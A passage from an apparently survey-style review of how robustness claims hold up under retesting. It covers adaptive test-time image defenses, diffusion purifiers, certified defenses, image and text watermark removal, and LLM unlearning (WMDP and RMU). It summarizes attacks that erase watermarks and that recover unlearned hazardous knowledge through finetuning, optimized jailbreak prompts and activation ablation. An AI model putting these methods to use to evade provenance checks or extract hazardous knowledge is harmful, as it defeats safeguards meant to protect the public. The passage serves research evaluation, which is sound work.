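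Both proofs are sound, and the disagreement is over which assumption fits real images. The leaderboard results seem to support Yang and colleagues, since an accuracy loss of nearly eight points was hardly inherent if more data and larger networks could shrink it to about one. The remaining 20-point gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is harder to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues also made a weaker argument that still looks right. Even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may get some of their accuracy from brittle features and lose it when robust training removes those features.

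### Nine defenses that adapt to each picture

Other researchers tried to add robustness after training, using defenses that adjust the image or the model for each new input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10, using each paper's threat model where it was clear. They also tested the underlying model without the defense.

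| What the defense does | Slowdown | Reported robust accuracy | Retest | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the network's internal signals (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the picture by a fixed rule, with noise | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adjusts the picture by a fixed rule | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
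| Adjusts the picture using a self-supervised task | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the picture in one learned step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adjusts the picture using a learned goal | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Does the same with a set of extra pictures | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Of the nine defenses, four made a robust model weaker and one made no difference. The generative cleaner kept 48% of the gain over the underlying model that its paper reported. The other eight each kept less than 20%, so their gains count as lost. All nine also slowed the model down, by up to 518 times.

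The differential-equation layer's apparent advantage came from a flaw in a good-faith test. Its developers generated adversarial images against the underlying model and tried them on the defended one, a sensible way around hidden gradients. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a model, and the underlying model was already robust, so most of the "attacks" they transferred were unaltered images. When Croce and colleagues transferred the most damaging alteration they could find for every image, the advantage disappeared.

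A more recent gain near the top of RobustBench also disappeared under a stronger attack. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, filters the internal signals of an already trained model. Added to the current leader, it scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaces the filter with a smooth approximation cut that to 73.1%, below the 73.7% the leader scored without it. Under this attack, MeanSparse also scored below the underlying model in a second CIFAR-10 entry and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

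Two other add-ons, each combining an ordinary network with a robust one, have done better. Both reach an ordinary accuracy of about 95.2%, higher than that of the normally trained model in the first table, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%. The 69.7% comes from the developers' own adaptive attack, so an outside team may still lower it.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its retest

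Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most ambitious recent claim in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their classifier takes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions as input. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, which often remain correct when an attack targets the final prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single overconfident layer can determine the result. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with a small amount of it. Attacks on the model also produced recognizable changes to the picture, such as cat-like shapes, which they took as a sign of real robustness.

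Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the official code and measured robust accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack. To check whether that test was reliable, they altered the model so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found only 60% of them.

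Their own attack used only known techniques. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD with 500 steps lowered robust accuracy to 54.0%. Creating the attack images on a copy of the model that averaged its predictions instead of using CrossMax lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the model's random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Adding a second attack gave final figures of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The shares retained are 18% and 28%, so the gain was lost on CIFAR-10 and reduced on CIFAR-100. Each dataset was tested with only 100 images, so the difference between those verdicts means little. The larger and adversarially trained versions, which had the highest claimed robustness, remain untested because their developers did not release them.

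The first version of the retest reported almost no remaining robustness, which Fort (2025) traced to an error in the attack in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Changes could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days and published corrected figures. They now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program. Few defenders get to audit the attack on their own work, and it's hard to know how many older retests would have needed similar corrections.

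Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model, a preliminary figure that no other team has confirmed. He also showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong answers as the model. If changes of 8/255 sometimes alter what people see, 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target, but two pictures are very weak evidence that they do.

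### Diffusion purifiers and other tests from 2025 and 2026

Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. The process is long and random, so attacking it properly takes a lot of compute. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), earlier retests had found that the method's robustness was overestimated, and robust accuracy was 45.8% in one of them.

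A popular shortcut for attacking such defenses calculates the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and compression leave pictures nearly unchanged, but that diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures a lot. Resisting only this shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a purifier is robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a more direct attack on a weak purifier with nine cleaning steps, which took two days on two high-end processors and left it with an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

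*AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and that PGD averaged over the randomness works better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training, so its results may well be too high. A weaker test inflates scores much less for adversarially trained models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened AutoAttack to save computation, and its scores were only about half a point above RobustBench's.

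*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports a more demanding test of its own defense for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The defense detects suspicious inputs and then edits the model. Under an attack designed to fool the classifier and avoid the detector at once, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model, so about two thirds of the gain remained. When the attack focused more on avoiding the detector, accuracy was 34.7%, so testing only that setting would have made the defense look much stronger. No outside team has published a retest yet.

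### Certified defenses

These figures could fall if someone builds a better attack. Certified defenses avoid this by proving that no permitted change to an image can alter the model's answer. One certified model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%. AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 32.6%, so future attacks can lower it by at most another 0.4 points. But the model's ordinary accuracy is only 44.7%, about half that of the adversarially trained models.

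Randomized smoothing is a certified method that works with larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture, often a thousand or so, and takes a vote. Altering the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. In the standard version, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, the answer cannot change within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

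where σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote (above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the straight-line distance over all the color values together. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that allows a change of about 1.5/255 per color value, well short of the usual 8/255. More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

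Within the certified radius, the guarantee holds against any attack, except for a small, preset chance that the sample of noisy copies was misleading. It does not cover larger changes, or changes such as rotation, which the distance used to define the radius measures poorly. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

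### Whether the standard is too strict

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers demand too much of defenses and too little of attacks. Tests usually give the attacker full access to the model and unlimited attempts. In practice, a classifier is one part of a larger system, and an attacker who has to send it thousands of odd queries is easy to notice. The paper examines a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, was assumed to know at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 entries.

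This is a fair criticism of many attack papers, but it does little to excuse the failed claims above. The nine test-time defenses and "Ensemble everything everywhere" were supposed to resist attacks at the standard budget, and mostly they didn't. A broken defense might still be useful in a product that limits queries and watches for suspicious ones, but attackers have full access to a model that anyone can download.

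## Watermarks, 2023 to 2026

Developers of watermarks for machine-made text or images claim both that people won't notice the mark and that a detector will still find it after someone edits the text or image. The classifier claims have a similar two-part structure. Watermark claims now matter legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark what their generators produce.

A watermark can survive incidental edits, such as cropping a picture or fixing a typo, but fail when someone edits specifically to remove it, for example to pass off a fake photograph as real.

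### How a mark gets into an image

Some methods add the mark to a finished picture. Older ones slightly change the picture's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that make it up. Newer ones train two neural networks together. One hides a message of perhaps 100 bits in the picture, and the other learns to read it back after random distortions. StegaStamp, from 2020, works this way and is meant to be readable even in a photograph of a printed picture.

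Other methods build the mark into the generation process, so only whoever runs the generator can add it. Diffusion models make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Tree-Ring, from 2023, puts a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the rings. Stable Signature, also from 2023, instead retrains the decoder to add the mark. The decoder is the last part of the generator and turns an internal representation into pixels.

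### How a mark gets into text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The best-known text watermark, KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red part. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little before each draw. A reader sees nothing odd, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

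z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If this text contains 80, z is 30/6.1, or 4.9, which would happen by chance in about one unmarked text in two million. If an editor then replaces half the tokens without regard to the mark, the surplus of 30 green tokens shrinks to about 15, and z falls to about 2.4. A detector would still catch the text at a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of unmarked texts, but would miss it at 3.09, which flags 0.1%.

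This example overstates KGW's reliability. The preceding tokens determine which tokens are green, so replacing one token can also change whether the next one counts as green. The Unigram variant avoids this by using one fixed green list. Detection is also harder in short texts. With 50 tokens and the same 40% share of green, z is only 2.4 before any editing.

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, changes how tokens are sampled instead of changing the model's scores. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key gives each a random-looking value, and the candidates are compared in pairs until one is left. In the setting meant to preserve quality, each token is as likely as it would be without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys. The detector recalculates the values for a text's tokens and checks whether they are unusually high. All these methods need the model to have several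 plausible tokens to choose from, so a short factual answer is hard to watermark.

### What counts as detected

A detection rate means little unless the tester also sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly flags. The tests below use false positive rates between 0.01% and 1%. Out of a million genuine photographs, a detector would wrongly flag 100 at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher.

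For watermarks that carry a message, the detector counts matching bits. A random guess at a 100-bit message gets about 50 right, so the detector must require 69 matches to hold false alarms to 0.01%. For a 30-bit message, it must require 26. The longer message can therefore be detected with up to 31% of its bits wrong, compared with 13% for the shorter one. Reading a message is harder than detecting it, because the error correction in StegaStamp and some similar methods fails once more than about 8 to 10% of the bits are wrong.

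Detectors almost never flag items without a watermark, so the share of the gain that remains after an edit is roughly the detection rate after the edit divided by the rate before it.

### Ordinary edits to images

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested three image watermarks against 26 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A regeneration attack adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to rebuild it. These are some of the detection rates, averaged over several strengths of each attack.

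| Edit or attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Regeneration | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
| Four rounds of regeneration | 44.3% | 0.0% | 90.9% |
| Attack on a homemade copy of the detector | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

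Brightness changes did almost no harm, and compression did fairly little. Cropping, rotation and blur did much more, although the averages include edits strong enough to clearly spoil the picture, especially for blur. The papers that introduced StegaStamp and Tree-Ring had tested only ordinary distortions like these, so even within the scope of those papers, the result depends on the edit.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, found the same weakness. It tested 32 image watermarks, 26 added after the image was made and 6 built in during generation, against 34 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Many methods that withstood compression, noise and moderate cropping failed when the image was rotated 30 degrees, because the detector could no longer locate the watermark. Methods with an explicit step for realigning the image did better.

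Detection also varied with image size. For the 24 added watermarks that carry a message, average detection across all the attacks rose from 59% on images of 299 by 299 pixels to 72.5% on images of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most of these methods shrink a large image before reading it, which smooths out some of the damage. A robustness figure measured at one image size may therefore be several points off at another.

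### Deliberate removal from images

Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) tested Tree-Ring and four other watermarking methods at a false positive rate of 1% in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*. Blurring, compression, cropping, noise and rotation could not remove the marks without spoiling the picture. They then assumed an attacker who knows the method but not the secret key, and has a weaker image generator to practice on. This attacker makes a practice key and tunes the attack against it.

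Detection fell to 5.2% for Tree-Ring, 6.3% for a method called RivaGAN, and 2% or less for the other three. The attacks left no visible damage and took less than an hour to prepare on one processor. Without tuning, the same image compressor failed against every method but one. Tuning on a single practice key was enough to defeat a different, real key. Lukas and colleagues saw this as a design flaw, because practice on one key should not help against another if keys are random enough. One of the five methods originally requires retraining the generator. They lacked the resources to do this and added its mark to finished pictures instead, so that test was only approximate.

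The last rows of the *WAVES* table show the results of attacks that require less knowledge. Regeneration erased Stable Signature almost completely because it rebuilds the picture with a different decoder, which wasn't trained to add the mark. StegaStamp did much better, with 94% still detectable after regeneration. But it alters the picture more visibly than most other watermarks do, which is also a safety tax.

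StegaStamp lost its lead once attackers could target it. In 2024 the NeurIPS machine learning conference held a watermark removal contest with two tracks of 300 marked pictures each. In one track, contestants knew that the marks were versions of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners left only 3.7% of those pictures detectable at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They attacked StegaStamp with an image-rebuilding model that they tuned in under two hours on one processor. Shifting the picture slightly sideways was enough to defeat Tree-Ring. In the other track, where contestants did not know the methods, 4.3% of the pictures remained detectable.

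The contest also scored picture quality, so the winners had to balance it against removing the marks. Their first version for the known methods left 2.3% of the marks detectable but scored 0.192 for quality, where lower is better. Repairing the detail, color and contrast improved the quality score to 0.153 but raised detection to 3.7%. Contestants could check their score up to five times a day, while a real attacker may get no such feedback.

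No method in *WARP* withstood every attack either. The most destructive attacks rebuilt the image with FLUX, a strong image generator, and brought detection close to zero for most marks added after generation. Built-in marks did best, particularly Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, which both place the mark in the starting noise. Building in the mark is probably not enough by itself, since Stable Signature is also built in and did badly in *WAVES*. *WARP* ran no fully adaptive attacks, so its detection rates are best read as upper limits.

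How much an attacker loses by regenerating a picture depends on what the picture is for. *WARP* found that pictures regenerated with FLUX scored as well as the watermarked originals or better on automatic measures of visual quality, but differed a lot from them on measures of similarity. An attacker who just needs a convincing fake therefore loses almost nothing, while one stealing a particular artwork might mind the changed details.

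### A second watermark on top

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether adding a second watermark removes the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) reported that a second watermark suppressed the first one's signal in all eight methods tested. Abud and colleagues found built-in watermarks practically immune to this attack.

"Suppressed" needs some unpacking. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which watermark a picture carried, then automatically applied the second mark that worked best against it. On ordinary photographs, at a false positive rate of 1%, they got these results:

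| First watermark | Type | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | Added | 2.9% |
| Stable Signature | Built in | 3.9% |
| Video Seal | Added | 4.6% |
| StegaStamp | Added | 22.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Built in | 28.0% |
| ZoDiac | Added | 46.4% |
| WAM | Added | 86.2% |
| RoSteALS | Added | 99.2% |

RoSteALS counts as suppressed because only 75% of its bits were still correct, too few to recover the message. But detecting a 100-bit mark at this false positive rate takes only 63 matching bits, so the detector still worked almost every time. RoSteALS could therefore still show that a picture was machine-made, but not identify its owner.

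The remaining two marks, both built in, did mostly disappear. The false positive rates can't explain the conflict, since Abud and colleagues used the stricter one, which should have made their marks easier to lose. The most likely cause is the choice of second watermark. Of the six that Bulychev and colleagues tried, only ZoDiac erased the built-in marks, and the others had little effect. *WARP* did not include ZoDiac, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

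ZoDiac is also unusual among watermarks because it rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model and writes a ring pattern into the noise, much as Tree-Ring does. Applying it to a picture marked with Stable Signature therefore amounts to regenerating the picture, and applying it to one marked with Tree-Ring writes over the place where the first mark is stored. The two ring patterns are so alike that the classifier mistook 142 ZoDiac pictures for Tree-Ring ones. Nobody has yet run ZoDiac against the other built-in marks in *WARP*, including Gaussian Shading, so it is unknown how far these effects extend.

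Both studies found that applying the same method a second time usually overwrites an added mark, although Abud and colleagues found that marks made with a secret key could survive if the second key was different. The second mark is normally readable afterwards, so whoever marked a picture last can claim to have made it.

The classifier also casts doubt on a suggestion by Lukas and colleagues that a provider could rule out adaptive attackers by keeping its method secret. It identified the right method, or the absence of one, for 95% of pictures like those in its training set and 88% of pictures from another collection. It wrongly detected a mark in about a third of the unmarked pictures in that second collection, but this mistake does little to hinder an attacker.

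### Ordinary edits to text

In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built WaterPark, a platform for testing text watermarks, and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives results for five watermarks on summaries of academic papers. Unbiased and Distortion-Free aim to leave the average probabilities unchanged.

| Watermark | Unedited | Synonyms | Typos | Swapped words | Paraphrase | Into French and back |
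|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99% | 89% | 22% | 43% | 49% | 22% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 92% | 32% | 42% | 50% | 23% |
| Unbiased | 98% | 92% | 3% | 0% | 10% | 26% |
| Unigram | 99% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Distortion-Free | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 74% | 98% |

This pattern fits how the watermarks work. KGW, SynthID-Text and Unbiased all depend on the preceding tokens, so one typo can change how the detector scores several tokens. Unigram avoids this by using a fixed green list, and Distortion-Free by relying on position. An earlier benchmark study had rated Unigram as not robust because it ignores context, but Liang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They also found that Unbiased, which earlier work had described as more robust than KGW to word replacement, was only comparable to KGW on that attack and did worse under paraphrasing. A fixed green list is presumably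 easier to discover, though, because an attacker with enough samples has only one list to work out.

Changing only the detector can make a watermark more robust, a rare case of extra safety with no loss of text quality. Giving more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options raised KGW's detection rate after typos from 22% to 47%.

Mixing watermarked text into human writing is harder to classify as an attack. When only a tenth of a document was watermarked, in one block, the detector missed KGW every time and caught SynthID-Text 4% of the time. The writer might be trying to evade detection, or might be a student who used a chatbot for one paragraph, in which case failing to flag the whole essay seems about right.

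### Deliberate removal from text, and its price

Whether text is still good after an attack matters more than whether the attack removes its watermark. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) measured both for Unigram, SynthID-Text and a scheme whose mark anyone can verify without a secret key, using 100 prompts and nine attacks. The publicly verifiable mark failed every time under all nine, even when the attack only swapped or deleted a few words. Pegasus, an automatic paraphraser, was the most successful attack on the other two, removing 23% of Unigram marks and 14% of SynthID-Text marks.

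Those two percentages make the watermark look more robust than it was, because Ng and colleagues counted a Unigram mark as removed only if z fell below zero, a lower score than many unmarked texts get. After paraphrasing, the average z was 0.93 with a standard deviation of 1.14. If the scores are roughly normal, about nine in ten fell below 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. No paraphrased text scored above 3.54.

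A similar calculation for SynthID-Text changes which attack looks strongest. Unmarked texts averaged 0.501 on its scale, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a threshold that flags 1% of them would be about 0.522. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average for marked texts to 0.510. By the paper's rule, that attack removed 11% of the marks, but at the 1% threshold it probably removed about 90%.

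Replacing words with synonyms, however, raised the number of grammatical errors from about 2 per text to 24. Paraphrasing left almost no errors but moved the wording further from the original, lowering an automatic similarity score by about 13%. Translating the text into German and back lowered the same score by only 6%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, put removal and quality into one measure. An attack succeeds only if the detector flagged the text before and not after, and if a judge model then gives the result at least 3 points out of 5. They tested six watermarks on three language models. For SynthID-Text on passages of web text, they give these counts for two of the models:

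| Attack | Detected before | Mark removed | Removed, and text good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word editing guided by the model's own probabilities | 191 | 186 | 49 |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 192 | 178 | 170 |

The first attack needs access that most outsiders don't have, and most of the text it produced failed the quality test. The second needs only the text and another language model, and 170 of its 178 removals passed. Crude edits therefore damage the text, but a competent rewrite loses almost no quality. Across all six watermarks, plain rewriting had the highest average success when only text that passed the quality test counted, and it still did when the judge's pass mark rose to 4.

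Li and colleagues used a judge model and no human raters, and a faithful rewrite could fail the test because the original was poor. They also ran a public implementation of SynthID-Text with a simple averaging detector, so Google's own system may do somewhat better. Their result probably differs from the 50% detection after paraphrasing in WaterPark because WaterPark used an older dedicated paraphraser.

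Some watermarks were weak even before any attack. The detector caught only 113 of 200 unedited SynthID-Text outputs for general instructions, compared with 192 of 200 for the web passages.

An attacker may also want to forge a watermark on text that the marked model never wrote. Li and colleagues tested two forgery methods on KGW. The detector accepted at most 1% of the forgeries from one method and 98 to 100% of those from the other, DE-MARK. Between 47 and 64% of DE-MARK's forgeries also passed the quality test. DE-MARK requires queries to the marked model and access to its token probabilities, which is far more access than rewriting requires. But if forgery is possible, a positive result can't prove that the marked model wrote the text.

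### Whether the mark lowers quality

The strongest evidence that a watermark can be harmless comes from a live trial of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. The trial covered about 20 million responses from the chatbot Gemini, some with the watermark and some without. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by about 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by about 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant.

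A trial of that size would have revealed any general drop in quality that users cared about. It is less informative about rare or specialized failures, such as subtle mistakes in code, because few people rate answers and a thumbs-up doesn't mean the user checked the answer. Nobody outside Google can repeat the trial. The small comparison in *Vaporizer* also found no drop in grammatical quality, with 2.3 errors per marked text and 2.7 per unmarked text. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its *Nature* paper that paraphrasing weakens the mark, so the rewriting results don't contradict its claims.

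Other text watermarks do seem to reduce text quality. In the same comparison, texts with the publicly verifiable watermark averaged 20 grammatical errors, against 9 without it, and were harder to read. Texts with the Unigram watermark averaged 3.4 errors, against 1.4 without it. These are automatic counts from 100 prompts, so the smaller difference may not mean much, but the larger one is hard to dismiss.

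The claim that watermarks leave image quality unchanged mostly holds for built-in marks. Abud and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures with each of the six built-in methods and 5,000 without a mark. For five of the six methods, the marked pictures scored slightly better than the unmarked ones on a standard measure of resemblance to real pictures. Only Stable Signature showed a noticeable drop on any measure of appearance, about 4% of the scale's range. Among the added marks, newer methods such as PixelSeal and InvisMark hide more bits with less visible change than older ones. But StegaStamp, one of the two most robust, is still among the most visible.

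### Can any watermark be strong?

Several theoretical results suggest that no future method will withstand every attacker. One, by Sadasivan and colleagues in 2023, limits how well any detector can separate machine text from human text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. D measures how different the two kinds of text are overall, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If paraphrasing lowers D to 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The limit is higher for long texts because small differences add up over many tokens and raise D, just as they raise z.

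Zhao and colleagues proved that adding noise to an image and then rebuilding it can remove any watermark that changes the image only slightly. The proof doesn't cover watermarks like Tree-Ring, which produce a different image from the start. This is consistent with results showing that some built-in watermarks survive the attack better.

The most general result is in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). It defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker can't remove without a significant loss of quality, and proves that none exists if the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that often keep it good. The attacker repeats such changes, undoing any that lower the quality, and so takes a random walk through the acceptable outputs. After enough steps, the result is almost independent of the original output. To keep false alarms low, the detector must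 flag very few unmarked outputs, so it most likely won't flag this one either.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. Some tasks may have few good answers, or no path of small changes from one to another, but then there is also little room for a watermark. The proof also doesn't show that the walk will be short. Li and colleagues tested a similar search as an attack on SynthID-Text, and it produced acceptable text without a detectable watermark less than half the time. Asking a language model to rewrite the passage worked much more often.

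## Unlearning in language models, 2024 to 2026

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained language model. Researchers first developed them for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's data from a model without training a new one. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on that data. More recently, researchers have turned to unlearning for safety. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, and a jailbreak can extract it. Unlearning would prevent this if it really removed the knowledge.

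The safety tax is hard to avoid because the forget set and the retain set overlap. Much of what a bioweapon maker would need to know is also useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

### WMDP and the claim for RMU

The most prominent test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous material, such as the precursors of a hazardous technique, but leave out the most sensitive material to avoid helping attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A model near that level probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score doesn't show that a model could help, because the model may be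 unable to combine the facts into a plan.

The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers build on. RMU retrains a few of the layers so that the activations become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on other text. Training minimizes

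‖h′(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

averaged over all tokens. Here h and h′ are the activations at one chosen layer before and after unlearning, x_f is text from the forget set, and x_r is text from the retain set. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c is a large number. The first term therefore pushes every hazardous token toward the same large, meaningless value, which the later layers can't interpret. The second term penalizes any change on the retain set, and α sets how much that matters. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on the hazardous topics. The retain set was a collection of Wikipedia articles.

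Li and colleagues reported that RMU removed nearly all the measured knowledge with almost no loss of other abilities. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and a conversation score fell from 7.33 to 7.10 out of 10. Results were similar on two larger models. None of the three older methods they tried on Zephyr-7B brought WMDP-Bio accuracy below 43.8%, and all three lowered MMLU accuracy far more than RMU did.

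Accuracy fell more in neighboring subjects than on MMLU as a whole. It dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Li and colleagues reported this themselves and concluded that RMU removes too much. When they used RMU to unlearn law, accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

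They also offered two pieces of evidence that the knowledge was really gone. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read answers from the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. GCG, an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, failed after 2,500 steps on an unlearned model, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original. The GCG test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

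### Ten unrelated training examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that its developers had released. The basic result replicated well. Unlearning reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, but MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

They then trained the unlearned model on ten examples from the retain set for biology, which leaves out the hazardous papers. Ten such examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to the WMDP questions, yet its accuracy rose to 61.6%, while MMLU changed by less than two points. With U = 64.4, C = 29.9 and S = 61.6, the share of the gain retained is

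(64.4 − 61.6) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 2.8 / 34.5 ≈ 8%

The slightly different scores that Li and colleagues originally reported for U and C give 6%. Either way, this attack eliminated the gain.

Łucki and colleagues also tried other ways to recover the knowledge. The shares in the last column follow from the same formula.

| Attack on RMU | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 100% |
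| Reading answers from the model's intermediate layers | 31.8% | 94% |
| Optimized prompt | 53.9% | 30% |
| Deleting 0.9% of the weights | 54.0% | 30% |
| Training on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 8% |
| Training on five examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 6% |
| Removing one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | −1% |

The last row shows that the change was shallow. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had found that an RMU model adds roughly the same large "junk" vector to its activations whenever it reads hazardous text. When they blocked that vector, the model mostly wrote coherently again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. They suspected that RMU had removed the rest more deeply. Łucki and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each layer and recovered all of the accuracy in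 biology, so the remaining biology knowledge was apparently still in the model too.

The optimized prompt came from a modified version of the kind of search that had failed in the original paper. RMU's junk vector disrupts the standard search, so a failed search is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to keep the model from recognizing the hazardous topic. They optimized the prompt on six WMDP questions, and it raised accuracy on the whole test. But the gain in multiple-choice accuracy overstates what an attacker would get, because with such prompts the model could discuss the topics but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

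The study applied RMU, ordinary refusal training on the hazardous topics, and negative preference optimization (NPO) to the same model. NPO trains the model away from the hazardous answers. After ten unrelated examples, refusal training retained 20% of its gain and NPO retained 34%, while RMU retained the least. Refusal training and NPO had a much higher safety tax than RMU, with MMLU at 49.7% and 52.1% respectively.

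### What the retest refutes

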